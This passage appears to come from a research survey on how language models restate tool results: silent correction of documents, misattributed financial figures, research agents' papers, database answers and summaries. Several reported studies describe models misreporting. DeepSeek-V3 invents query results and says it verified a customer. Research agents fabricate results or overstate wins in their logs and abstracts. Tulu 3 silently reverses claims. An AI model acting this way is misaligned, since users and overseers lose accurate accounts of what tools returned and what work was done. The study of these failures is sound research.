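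Pushing a model the other way, toward following its tools, seems harder. In a small preliminary test, Varlamov and colleagues tried this on Gemma with similar amplification, but barely increased how often it kept a correct answer. When they amplified strongly, the model gave neither the tool's answer nor its stored one.

### Documents that models correct without notice

A search tool can also return a document that makes a false claim. If the user asks what the document says, a faithful answer reports that claim. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested whether models do this, using 940 pairs of short reports written in an institutional style. The reports in each pair differed only in that one made a claim models agree with and the other made the opposite claim. The researchers asked 22 models and training versions of models to summarize the reports.

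An answer counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer. Hedging, inserted words such as "falsely", refusals and reversals of the claim counted as unfaithful. Every model was less faithful to reports that conflicted with its stored knowledge, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The gap was 7.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 26.1 for the 70B version, so it can be larger in more capable models.

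The type of failure matters as much as the rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, but on safety-related reports it refused in 46.6% of cases, which a user can see, and reversed the claim in only 1.3%. The open model Tulu 3 70B reversed 46.9% of such claims without any indication, so a user would think the report contained the opposite claim.

Tulu's developers published versions from several stages of its training, and the version before DPO reversed only 6.2%. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the preference examples trained the model to treat a faithful summary of a harmful claim as the worse answer. When they rebuilt the examples so that faithful summaries were the preferred answers and repeated the DPO stage on a smaller model, its gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

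Safety training explains only part of the problem, however. Removing the safety data from training made summaries of safety-related reports more faithful but made summaries of factual and mathematical reports slightly less faithful. The factual and mathematical reports are closer to most tool results, and the gap for them was smaller. When the researchers asked for a one-sentence answer instead of a summary, the open models averaged a gap of 30.6 points on safety-related reports, 9.5 on factual and mathematical ones, and 0.5 on matters of opinion.

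Silent reversal may also be less common outside the laboratory. Given 328 real posts containing health misinformation, seven models produced only two reversals in 4,592 answers. They often softened the claims instead, such as by writing that a post "claims" something the post stated as fact. This is a reasonable way to report a doubtful source in many settings, though it counts as unfaithful here.

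### The case for correcting openly

An open correction gives the returned value and, separately, the reason for doubting it, so the user learns of a possible error and still has the tool's value if the model is wrong. The user has no way to notice a silent correction, which is harmful whenever the model's knowledge is out of date. In a study by Varlamov and colleagues, two annotators judged 100 conflict scenarios and generally preferred answers that stated the disagreement.

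Getting models to do this is harder. When one of the tested prompts told Llama-3.1-8B to state any discrepancy and to answer "UNKNOWN" if it couldn't tell which side was right, the share of correct tool results it followed fell from 88% to 24%. The "UNKNOWN" instruction may have caused most of that drop. The study didn't test a prompt that requires the returned value every time and allows a note beside it.

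A strict instruction to be faithful can also make a model less faithful. Zahraei and colleagues told fifteen models to add no knowledge, opinion or judgment of their own. Most became more faithful, but five became less so. Without the instruction, Gemma-3 12B had often reported a claim accurately and added a disclaimer. The instruction ruled out disclaimers, and the model's faithfulness fell by 26.3 points on one group of safety-related reports.

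Openly questioning a tool's result also has a drawback, because a model with outdated knowledge will raise false alarms, and users who see many of them may stop reading them. A note is probably worth including when the gap is large enough to affect a decision. For the share price, the model could write, "The price tool returned $46. That is far below the roughly $180 I expected, so it may be worth checking for a share split or an error." If another program reads the answer and accepts only one number, the model should return 46.

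## Correct figures attached to the wrong thing

Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, how many shares of the games company Take-Two Interactive the Point72 investment group held at the end of 2022. The model answered 256, a number it copied exactly from a report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. But those shares belonged to a single firm in the group. The group held 2,854,645 in total, about 11,000 times as many.

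Searching the tool result for the number would not catch this error, because the number is there. The same search would catch many copying errors and most values the model supplied from stored knowledge.

### The five parts of a binding

*NumTrace*, the benchmark that produced this example, contains real failures of all five parts of a binding.

| Part | What the model reported | What the figure referred to |
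|---|---|---|
| Entity | 256 Take-Two shares for the Point72 group (GPT-6 Astra) | One firm in the group |
| Quantity | $4,892 million as ExxonMobil's debt due within a year (Claude Opus 5.5) | Only the long-term debt falling due. With bank loans, the total was $4,955 million |
| Period | $7,832 million as Microsoft's current portion of long-term debt at the end of fiscal 2026 (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) | A balance from a first-quarter report. The year-end figure was $9,227 million |
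| Unit | "$0.54 million" in deferred pay at JPMorgan Chase (Claude Opus 5.5) | $542. The model read a column of dollars as thousands |
| Scope | 23,240,649 Broadcom shares for the Prudential group (Claude Opus 5.5) | The holding of one member, Jennison Associates. The group held 28,526,203 |

Entity and scope errors often occur together, and Zhu and colleagues count the Point72 answer as both. The errors can also occur separately. If a model reports an executive's balance in one savings plan as the balance in all plans, it has the right person but the wrong scope.

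The information needed to interpret a number is often not next to it. Large investment managers list their holdings each quarter on Form 13F. They reported values in thousands of dollars until 3 January 2023 and have reported them in dollars since. The rows the models received had no unit, so even a model that read a row correctly needed the filing date and a rule from elsewhere to know whether the value was in dollars or thousands of dollars.

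Fiscal periods cause similar trouble because companies name their financial years differently. A year that ends in March 2025 is fiscal 2024 at some companies and fiscal 2025 at others. In *FinRetrieval*, Kim and Huang (2026) tested agents on 500 questions about single values in a financial database sold by their employer, Daloopa. They found that Claude was 5.6 percentage points more accurate on US companies than on others, and traced the gap to mismatched fiscal periods. Among companies whose year ends in December, accuracy was higher outside the US. The agent may have introduced some of these mismatches when requesting the data, not when reporting it.

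### How NumTrace scores a figure

*NumTrace* has 540 questions about a fixed collection of 2,163 documents, nearly all of them SEC filings. Of the questions, 120 concern financial statements, 200 executives' deferred pay and 220 Form 13F holdings. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each answered every question once, in the same four stages:

1. The model writes up to six search queries, and each returns five passages.
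2. It quotes the lines it needs.
3. It chooses a scale and a formula for each figure, and software does the arithmetic.
4. It writes a short report with a citation after each number.

A scoring program then judges each numerical claim separately on value, binding and support. A claim passes on value if its digits match the number in the cited passage or, for a calculated figure, if the inputs match and the arithmetic is right. It passes on binding if all five parts are right. The value check ignores factors of a thousand, so "$0.54 million" for $542 passes on value but fails on binding. A claim passes on support if the cited document is authoritative, no later version has replaced it, and it backs both the number and its meaning.

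Zhu and colleagues call a claim that passes on value and fails on binding "right number, wrong account". If *V* is 1 for a pass on value and 0 for a failure, and *B* is the same for binding, the rate of such errors over *N* scored claims is

(1/*N*) × Σ *V*(1 − *B*)

A claim has this error when its number is right but attached to the wrong thing. Calculating the error rate requires the results of two checks for each claim, one on the value and one on the binding (what the number is attached to), because the same overall pass rates can produce different error rates. Suppose 90 of 100 claims pass on value and 90 pass on binding. If the same ten claims fail both checks, the error rate is 0%. If ten fail only on value and another ten only on binding, it is 10%.

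| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored claims | 1,454 | 1,347 | 1,568 |
| Pass on value | 99.0% | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Pass on binding | 93.8% | 94.7% | 84.6% |
| Right number, wrong account | 6.2% | 5.3% | 14.9% |
| Share of all failing claims | 81.8% | 77.2% | 67.5% |

The last row is partly a product of the scoring rules. When a model does correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs, the program records the result as a right number attached to the wrong quantity, though most people would call it a wrong answer. Without those cases, the shares fall to 72%, 62% and 54%, still more than half of each model's failures.

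The errors were concentrated in questions about the combined holdings of a group. On these questions, about 91% of claims passed the value check but only 42–49% passed the binding check. For questions about one firm's position on the same form, 88–100% passed the binding check. Group questions made up 11% of the benchmark but produced 44% of the wrong-account errors. In half of those errors, the figure was exactly one firm's holding, as with Point72.

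Comparing each figure with the known correct answer catches most of these errors, but it misses 37 wrong-account claims whose figures happened to equal the correct answer. One of them took a 50% limit on deferred pay from Apple's 2024 statement when the question asked about 2022. The limit was the same in both years, so a user would not have been misled, but the same error would mislead a user if the limit had changed.

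### How reliable the scores are

Binding is hard to score automatically. During development, Zhu and colleagues found 18 kinds of mistake in their scoring program. Fixing them raised Claude's pass rate on binding from 70.8% to 93.8%, with no change to its answers.

A financial analyst checked 360 claims against the filings after the program was frozen. Based on the analyst's judgments, an estimated 20% of the claims the program failed on binding were correct, and about 5% of those it passed were wrong. Overall, the analyst's estimated pass rate was 88.0%, close to the program's 90.6%. But the program was too lenient on group holdings. The analyst rejected 11 of the 14 sampled group claims it had passed and accepted only 1 of the 59 it had failed. The analyst saw labels from two language models before deciding, which may have influenced these judgments.

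The result on group holdings is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain because the questions draw on only nine usable groups. Resampling those groups gives a range of 29% to 68% for Claude's pass rate. The overall figures also aren't a reliable ranking of the models, because Claude and GPT declined to give about 17–18% of the figures requested while DeepSeek declined only 3%, and the program could not score 37% of the numerical claims Claude wrote.

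### Where the wrong binding begins

None of these percentages is a rate of restatement errors, because they come from complete runs, including the search. Zhu and colleagues log the stage at which each failing claim first goes wrong but publish no totals by stage, so it is unknown how many errors first appeared in the written report and how many came from retrieval or extraction. In their detailed records, they trace the Point72 error, an ExxonMobil error like the one in the table and a wrong figure for the bank Jefferies to the second stage, in which the model quotes lines, but a few illustrative cases can't establish a proportion.

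The stage label also shows only where an error becomes visible. If the search never returned the rows for the other Point72 firms, the model could not have quoted them. In a separate trial with standard queries, the search found all the passages needed for 57% of questions, but for only 10% of questions about a manager's three largest holdings.

*FinDeepIndicator* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) breaks down errors on a similar task, in which agents find financial data online and calculate indicators such as a company's ratio of debts to assets. The researchers identified the first error in each of 300 failed answers. In 87.7%, that error concerned the data, including wrong time periods (10.2%) and wrong units (7.6%). In only three answers (1.0%) was it reporting the wrong item at the end, such as an intermediate value instead of the count requested. When the researchers supplied the formula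 and the data, accuracy on company accounts and economic statistics generally rose above 80%.

That suggests most binding errors in financial research start before the answer is written. But counting only the first error understates later ones, because we can't tell whether an agent that collected the wrong year's data would have reported the right year correctly. The split also depends on how a system is built. Many assistants have no separate step for quoting lines, so the model chooses the row as it writes. If the tool had returned all the rows to such an assistant, reporting one firm's holding as the group's would be a restatement error.

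Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors in long reports written by AI-Q, an Nvidia system in which several agents pass information to one another. They attributed 84.7% of the errors to the agent that assembles the final report. About 31% of that agent's errors, or roughly a quarter of all errors, were statements its input did not support, and the rest were faulty citations. The study counted errors in sentences of all kinds, so it doesn't show how often correct figures were attached to the wrong thing.

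### Wrong pairings with everything in view

Laboratory tests can remove the search step by putting all the facts in the model's input. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied how nine open models answer questions such as "Who loves pie?" after reading that Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie. A model can use position, by working out that pie is in the second clause and taking the name from there. It can also look for the word paired with "pie", or follow an internal pointer straight to "Ann".

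To tell these methods apart, the researchers transferred internal activity from a run on a rearranged text, so that each method would produce a different answer. In a small Google model reading 20 such clauses, position controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and its influence spread over neighbouring clauses. In a long table, this spread could lead a model to give one row's value to the row beside it. The experiments show which method a model relies on but don't measure how often it answers wrongly.

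A model can also write the wrong pairing while its internal state still contains the right one. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave small open models eight names, each paired with a task, followed by 64 random tokens, and then asked for one person's task. They trained a simple classifier to predict the answer from the model's internal activity. On questions the models got wrong, the classifier identified the correct task about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for a random guess among the eight.

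In a related test, pushing the models' internal activity towards the classifier's answer raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points across eight models, though it also made some correct answers wrong. So at least some binding errors arise in the last step, when the model has the right pairing available but writes another. These errors may be rare in leading models when the list is this short, since the largest model tested, with 14 billion parameters, already answered 98% of the questions correctly.

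### Real numbers in the wrong experiment

AI research agents run experiments, save the results in files and then write papers that restate these tool results. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, October 2026) checked papers from a benchmark in which nine agents each worked on 15 open scientific problems. The benchmark's judge model had passed 21 of the 135 submissions on research integrity.

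Two of the researchers labelled 256 numbers from these papers by hand. Of the 211 that reported results, 158 matched the result the text described. Another 47 appeared in the agent's files only as figures for something else, and 6 had no match. After adjustment for how the sample was drawn, about four in five unsupported numbers were in the files but referred to something else.

One paper gave 0.045 as the error of a new method, but the matching entry in the files was a standard deviation of 0.0453 from a different run. Another gave a fidelity of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but that value belonged to the baseline. A third reported the result of a single run as the average of three.

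"Four in five" is best read as an upper limit on these apparent mix-ups, because the files contain so many numbers that almost any value will match something. Alfaqeeh and colleagues showed this by adding 7 to the last decimal place of each number, which turns 0.4583 into 0.4590, and searching the files again. About 88% of these false numbers also turned up. An invented figure would therefore usually look like a real one in the wrong place. One paper reported a multiplier of 1.57, and the match was a timer reading of 1.57 seconds, which seems an unlikely source.

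For the same reason, searching for a number is a poor test of a claim. The search accepted 50 of the 53 unsupported numbers.

### What a stricter checker can certify

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also compares the words around a number with the label of each matching entry. If *C* is the set of words around the number in the paper and *E* the set in the entry's label and file name, the score is

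|*C* ∩ *E*| / (√|*C* ∪ *E*| × √|*C*|)

The numerator counts shared words, and the denominator lowers the score of long labels that overlap with everything. The checker certifies a number if its highest-scoring entry scores at least 0.12 and scores higher than the best entry for each of up to ten slightly altered values.

One paper reported a half-chain entropy of 0.8749 bits. The files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". This match scored 0.38, so the checker certified the number. Another paper gave 0.1000 as an experimental result. That value occurred 24 times in the files, but the best match, a configuration setting, scored 0.11, and the checker did not certify it.

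Of the 85 hand-labelled numbers that the checker certified, 78 (92%) were correctly attributed. A certificate is therefore good evidence that a number comes from the result the paper describes, though the experiment may still be flawed. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human labellers, accepted 95% of the correctly attributed numbers, compared with 49% for the checker. But it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, compared with 7 for the checker.

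The checker left 126 of the labelled numbers uncertified, but 80 of those were correctly attributed, so treating "not certified" as "wrong" would have flagged more correct attributions than incorrect ones. In a sample of 37 of the correctly attributed numbers it missed, the checker had most often matched the number to another entry, such as a line in a log. In other cases, the sentence contained several numbers, which diluted the word overlap, or neighbouring results had nearly identical labels.

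This matters for the largest part of the study, in which the checker went through 14,577 numbers in 99 submissions. (Most of the others had files too large to process.) On average, it certified 76% and 63% of the numbers in papers by two OpenAI agents, and between 8% and 17% for the other seven agents. In the labelled sample, it was no better at recognising correct numbers from one of the OpenAI agents than from the rest, so the gap probably reflects a real difference in how well the numbers can be traced. The percentages are not accuracy rates, though. For Claude Opus 5.5, the checker certified 14% of the numbers, while 99% of them occurred somewhere in its files. The share that belongs to the results described is probably between those two figures, and narrowing the range would take more labelling by hand.

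## Answers written from database queries

Most text-to-SQL evaluations end when the database returns its rows. The usual score, execution accuracy, is the share of questions for which the model's query returns the same result as a reference query. Two systems with the same score could therefore differ widely in what they tell users about the rows they retrieve.

Benchmarks built around conversation can also leave the model's replies ungraded. In *Rethinking Text-to-SQL*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,072 tasks on 13 databases, with a second model playing the user. They scored each task by comparing the final state of the database with the expected one, and did not grade the replies. About 29% of the operations in the reference solutions only read data. A model could misreport what it read without losing marks, unless the error led the simulated user to ask for the wrong change.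 The τ-bench agent that gave a customer the wrong departure time got full marks for the same reason.

The study did count one kind of false statement, in which a model wrote a query and then made up the result without waiting for the database. The rate was 44.3% for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.1% for GPT-4o. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 invented the ID number 14 for a customer whose real number was 8, and said it had verified her identity. This isn't a restatement error, because there was no result yet to restate, but the customer couldn't tell the difference.

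### Early work on the written reply

Researchers were grading replies to database questions before today's language models existed. For *CoSQL*, Er, Yu and colleagues (2019) collected 3,007 conversations about 200 databases. Crowd workers asked the questions. Students who knew SQL wrote the queries, sent back the result tables and described each query and its result, so the workers could compare the description with the table.

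One task Er and colleagues built from this material was to write the description, given the query, its result and the database's structure. Because the query was supplied, a bad description could not result from a bad query. Three students judged whether 100 descriptions from each of three methods preserved the query's logic. The researchers also calculated BLEU, a score for how many word sequences a text shares with a human-written reference.

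| Method | BLEU | Logically correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in the sentence from the most similar known query | 9.3 | 41% |
| Neural network | 14.1 | 27% |
| Neural network that can copy words from its input | 15.1 | 35% |

The method with the lowest BLEU score was the most often correct. Er and colleagues suggest that the networks had learned which words tend to accompany certain queries but had not kept the logic. A reply can share nearly all its words with the reference and still get the crucial condition wrong, such as by writing "over 40" instead of "under 40". The percentages are weak evidence about current models, which write far better, but word overlap is a weak test of correctness for any model.

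### BiomedSQL grades the rows and the answer

In *BiomedSQL*, Koretsky, Willey and colleagues (2025) scored current models on both writing database queries and answering questions from the results. Their test set has 546 questions, and their database has ten tables on genes, diseases and drugs, the largest with 72 million rows. A model first writes a query. After the database runs it, the model receives the question, the query and the returned rows, and is told to answer concisely using no other information.

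The researchers measure execution accuracy by comparing the identifiers of the returned rows with those from an expert's query, or by comparing the numbers if the question asks for a count. GPT-4o grades response quality by comparing the written answer with a reference answer. An exact match earns 3 points, a very close answer with minor inaccuracies earns 2, and a partly accurate answer with significant omissions earns 1. GPT-4o deducts up to one point for irrelevant information, and an admission of not knowing scores −1. Answers with at least 2 points pass.

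| | Execution accuracy | Answers that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 58.1% | 81.8% |
| Claude-4.5-Opus | 58.4% | 80.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.5% | 75.3% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 33.7% | 71.1% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash with ReAct | 48.9% | 60.4% |
| Human experts (on a sample of questions) | 90.0% | 95.0% |

GPT-4o seems to be a reasonable judge here. A human expert also graded 100 of the answers, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.89. The expert passed 55 answers and GPT-4o passed 53, but they may not have passed the same ones. The rank correlation doesn't measure how often they disagreed about a pass.

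The two rows for Gemini-2.0-Flash show that a developer who chose a version by execution accuracy alone would have picked the one with worse answers. ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls (here for up to five rounds), raised execution accuracy by 15 percentage points but lowered the share of passing answers by 11. One possible reason is that the ReAct version used a different instruction for the final answer, which asked for an explanation of the results and did not forbid outside information. The model also became less likely to say that it didn't know.

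### Right answers from the wrong rows

Every model in the study had more passing answers than correct query executions. This seems odd if an answer depends on the rows its query returns, but Koretsky and colleagues give several reasons for it.

A faulty query can still lead to a correct answer. If no approved drug targets a certain gene, a faulty query may also find none, and the answer "no" is then right by luck. A query that sorts genetic variants by the strength of their link to a disease but omits the cut-off for significance returns extra rows, yet the strongest variant still comes first. Some questions also have more than one valid query, so rows that differ from those returned by the expert's query aren't necessarily wrong.

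Knowledge from training could be another reason. The judge model is given the reference answer and the model's answer but not the rows, so it would pass a correct answer that drew on training and ignored the rows. The instruction forbids drawing on training, but models don't always follow such instructions.

### What the two scores imply about restatement

It is tempting to subtract one score from the other, or to conclude from 81.8% that Gemini-3-Pro rarely misreports a result. Neither works, because the totals don't show which questions the wrong answers belong to. Two very different situations would produce the same scores:

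| Share of all questions | If wrong answers follow only wrong rows | If wrong answers follow only correct rows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rows, passing answer | 58.1% | 39.9% |
| Correct rows, failing answer | 0% | 18.2% |
| Wrong rows, passing answer | 23.7% | 41.9% |
| Wrong rows, failing answer | 18.2% | 0% |

The model never fails after a correct query in the middle column, but it fails after about 31% of them (18.2 / 58.1) in the right-hand column. The right-hand case is very unlikely because every faulty query would have to lead to a good answer, but the totals alone don't rule it out.

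Some of the failing answers amount to "I don't know," which is unhelpful but doesn't mislead anyone about a value. These made up 52.4% of Gemini-3-Pro's failing answers. Excluding them, 8.7% of all questions got a wrong or seriously incomplete answer, and the upper limit falls from 31% to about 15%.

For OpenAI's o3-mini, the paper's appendix allows a narrower estimate. Koretsky and colleagues measured how closely execution and answer scores go together with Cramér's V, which is 0 for unrelated scores and 1 for a perfect association. They found 0.48. If *e* is the execution accuracy, *q* the share of passing answers and *c* the share of questions with both correct rows and a passing answer, then for a simple pass-or-fail score

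V = (*c* − *eq*) / √(*e*(1 − *e*)*q*(1 − *q*))

o3-mini had *e* = 0.535 and *q* = 0.733. If every correct execution had led to a passing answer, *c* would equal *e* and V would be about 0.65. A V of 0.48 gives *c* = 0.498 instead, so about 3.7% of all questions had correct rows and a failing answer. That is about 7% of the correct executions. The researchers calculated V on the full range of scores, and merging scores into pass and fail can only lower it, so 7% is a minimum. Correct rows also went with better answers, so the failure rate after them should be no higher than the overall rate of 26.7%.

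o3-mini probably failed to give a passing answer after 7% to 27% of its correct queries, but its rate of restatement errors could fall outside this range. The rate could be lower because admissions of not knowing made up 7.8% of all o3-mini's answers, more than enough to account for the whole minimum. A query can also return the right row identifiers without the column that the answer needs, which leaves the model nothing to restate. The rate could be higher because an answer with "minor inaccuracies" passes, and a slightly wrong dose or percentage might count as minor. Of the 55 answers that the human expert passed, 22 scored less than the full 3 points.

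### Totals, ranks and "most"

Many statements in an answer do not come directly from any cell in the query result. The model works them out as it writes, so it can make arithmetic or logic errors even if it copies every value correctly.

In the orders example, paid orders from the North were worth €184,250, or 47.7% of the €386,630 total for the three loaded regions. "Nearly half of the value came from the North" is fair, as long as the answer mentions that the East is missing. "Most of the value came from the North" is false, and a manager who read it would think the North outsold the other two regions together. The similarly worded "the North sold the most" is true of the loaded regions, since it only requires the North to be ahead of each of the others.

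A region's rank can depend on which quantity is compared. The North leads in number of orders and total order value, but the West has the largest average order, at about €500 compared with €447 in the North and €432 in the South. A model that writes "the North has the biggest orders" has probably carried the ranking over from the column it just read. A table for one quarter also can't support a statement that sales are rising, because a trend needs a second period for comparison.

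*Knowing When to Ask* (Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues, 2024), from Google's DataGemma project, measured the difference between quoting data and drawing inferences from it. The researchers connected models to Data Commons, a large collection of public statistics. In one design, a small model turned the user's question into simpler ones, Data Commons returned tables, and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the answer from them. The researchers tried two sizes of small model, and evaluators checked the answers against the tables.

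| | With the 9B question writer | With the 27B question writer |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted statistics that were accurate | 98.6% of 210 | 98.9% of 190 |
| Inferences that were accurate | 71.9% of 82 | 76.4% of 123 |
| Inferences that were incorrect | 6.1% | 19.5% |
| Inferences without support in the data | 22.0% | 4.1% |

In all, about 5 of 400 quoted statistics were wrong, compared with about 52 of 205 inferences. An incorrect inference might omit a country that belongs in the top five. One unsupported inference was that a median age of 35 indicates many young professionals and families, which median age alone can't show.

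The evaluation was small, and the project's own team did most of it. Of 101 test questions, only 24 in one column and 29 in the other produced answers with statistics from the tables. The same model wrote the answers in both columns, so the shift from unsupported to incorrect inferences may reflect different tables or differences in how evaluators separated the two categories. The inputs were also long, averaging 38,000 tokens on a set of generated questions, which makes it easy to overlook a country. Gemini 1.5 Pro is also an old model by now. Still, the gap between quoting and inferring is far too large to be due to sampling chance.

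Newer agents still make mistakes of this kind. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, examined 800 runs in which agents carried out research tasks and wrote reports. In one run, an agent tried to beat reference scores on six problems. It wrote in its log that it had beaten five, but its own figures showed four improvements and two clear losses.

A derived figure can also mislead even when it is correct. Another agent reported that its simple forecasting model had an error 22.4% lower than a neural network's. The arithmetic was right, but the network had learned so little that it did only slightly better than predicting the average every time. The agent noticed this and called the finding "uninterpretable" in its review section, yet it opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure.

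Fei and colleagues used an AI judge with access to each run's code, logs and data. In 77.5% of the runs, it found conclusions that did not follow from the experiments, and in 60.5% it found claims that could not be traced to the code or logs. Both categories include badly designed experiments and work that the agent never did, so neither figure is a rate of restatement errors. Invented results were rarer, ranging from 3 of 100 runs with Claude Opus 4.8 to 36 of 100 with Qwen3.7-max. The judge agreed fairly well with human experts overall (a kappa of 0.75), but Fei and colleagues don't report agreement for each category.

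### Testing a statement by running it as a program

Words such as "all", "some" and "most" have exact enough meanings for a program to test. Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, use a standard definition from the study of meaning. If *R* is the set of things a sentence is about and *S* the set of things with the stated property, "most *R* are *S*" is true when

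|*R* ∩ *S*| > ½|*R*|

The sentence "most orders came from the North" is false because the North had 412 of the 871 paid orders, which is less than half (435.5). "All" would require every paid order to have come from the North, "some" at least one, and "no" none.

Eida and colleagues tested four open models on 100 invented tables with 15 rows and 5 to 10 columns each. The procedure had three steps:

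1. The model read a table and wrote 20 statements about it, such as that all patients had a systolic blood pressure between 112 and 156.
2. The same model wrote a short Python program to test each statement. It saw the column names and the statements but not the values, so it could not tailor the program to them.
3. Software ran the programs on the table and recorded whether each statement was true.

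By this test, the share of true statements ranged from 48.7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 93.8% for gpt-oss-120b. At least 96% of each model's statements referred only to things in the table. The smaller models' errors were therefore mainly in how they related the values, as in DataGemma's inferences.

Because the models wrote their own tests, people also checked the statements for 30 tables per model:

| Model | True according to the programs | True according to people | Agreement |
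|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 56.3% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.3% | 75.3% | 91.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 89.0% | 92.3% | 96.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.3% | 96.5% | 97.5% |

The programs were too strict more often than too lenient. Of 211 disagreements, 172 were true statements that a program had rejected. Some programs tested "most" as if it meant "all", so a single exception made the statement false. Others rejected "X or Y" when only one of the two held. At least eight reported finding no violations but still returned "false".

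By these counts, a program's approval is much more reliable than its rejection. Of the 2,400 statements in the sample, the programs accepted about 1,790 and rejected about 610. Only 39 of the accepted statements were false (about 2%), but 172 of the rejected ones were true (about 28%). A system that deleted every rejected statement would lose many true ones, so it makes more sense to have the model or a person recheck them. The 2% is an average over all four models and depends on how many statements are false to begin with.

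The results for real answers could be better or worse. Each model wrote its own statements, and gpt-oss-20b tended to write ones with "all", so part of its accuracy may come from the kind of statements it wrote. The pipeline also lost 5 to 22 of the 100 tables, depending on the model, because the model failed to produce statements or working programs. A tidy 15-row table is also much easier than a business database for both the writer and the program.

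Even a perfect program tests a statement only against the rows it receives. The orders table has no rows for the East. "All orders from the East are paid" therefore passes the strict test for "all", because the table contains no unpaid order from the East. "The North leads all regions" passes too. The program would also need the note that the East's data hasn't loaded, and a rule for using that note.

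## Summaries of retrieved passages

When a search tool returns prose, a program can't check the model's summary by counting rows or looking up a cell, as it could for a claim about tabular data such as "most orders came from the North". A model can word the same finding in dozens of ways, and a qualification may be two sentences away from the figure it limits. A checker therefore has to judge whether the passage as a whole supports the answer.

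A faithful answer has to keep the passage's hedges (words such as "may"), the conditions under which a finding holds, its date, and its attribution, meaning who measured or claimed it. Suppose a town councillor asks whether giving bus drivers feedback saves fuel, and a search tool returns this passage:

> From March to May 2025, the transport office tested weekly driving feedback on 40 diesel buses at one depot. Fuel use fell by 6%, though the office says milder weather may explain part of the drop. The company that sells the feedback software expects savings of up to 15% across a whole fleet.

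| Error type | Faulty answer | Why it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Lost qualification | "In a 2025 test on 40 buses, weekly feedback cut fuel use by 6%." | The weather may explain part of the drop. |
| Merged sources | "The transport office found savings of 6% to 15%." | The office measured 6%. The 15% is the seller's forecast. |
| Widened claim | "Weekly feedback lowers bus fuel use by about 6%, though weather may play a part." | One spring at one depot has become a rule for buses in general. |
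| Unsupported addition | "Fuel use fell by 6% as drivers braked more gently." | The passage doesn't describe how anyone drove. |

All four answers would pass a check that their figures appear in the passage, because it contains both 6% and 15%. An answer can also mislead by omission. "The company that sells the software expects savings of up to 15%" is faithful to the passage, but a councillor who read only that sentence would not learn that the one actual test found 6%.

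Doctors have found similar errors in summaries of medical conversations and records. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* (2026), which covers calls about moving heart-attack patients between hospitals, the model several times reported a drug as given when the referring doctor had said it was under consideration or ready to give. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (2026), a summary changed the severity of a patient's narrowed heart valve from "moderate" to "severe". A summary in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (2025) attributed a higher dose of a diabetes drug to "worsening control". According to the record, the doctor raised the dose because the patient had tolerated the lower one, and the blood test that could have shown worse control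 was still to come.

Some additions are harder to classify because they may be true. One transfer call concerned a patient with an altered mental state and a history of cirrhosis. The model inferred hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder that liver disease can cause, though nobody on the call had named it.

Many of the labels for errors in these summaries come from *RAGTruth* and *FaithBench*, two collections of model answers with errors marked by people. *RAGTruth* distinguishes statements that conflict with the passage from statements that have no basis in it. *FaithBench* adds labels for additions that readers would find harmless and for cases on which annotators could reasonably disagree. An added mention of encephalopathy, for example, might be harmless to a doctor who recognises it as a guess, but not to one who mistakes it for the referring doctor's diagnosis.

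### Wider claims in summaries of research

Scientific abstracts are useful for studying how summaries broaden claims, because they usually state who took part, for how long and what the comparison was. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles. The models received the texts directly, so retrieval errors could not affect the summaries.

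Peters and Chin-Yee counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category without a quantifier ("parental warmth is protective"), used the present tense or recommended an action. In one abstract, the conclusion was that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. In Llama 3.3 70B's summary, the drug was "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary left out the dose, the duration, the comparison with a placebo and the body mass index result, and added a claim of safety that was not in the abstract's conclusion.

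The next table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts introduced a generalised conclusion that the abstract did not contain.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that also forbade inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 8 |

Twenty of the abstracts already contained a generalised conclusion, so a summary could introduce one in only 80 cases. ChatGPT-4o introduced one in 60% of those cases.

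Prompts that forbade inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion across all the models, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Strict instructions to be faithful had also backfired with some of the models that Zahraei and colleagues tested. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, worked better. In a smaller set of summaries, reducing it from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%.

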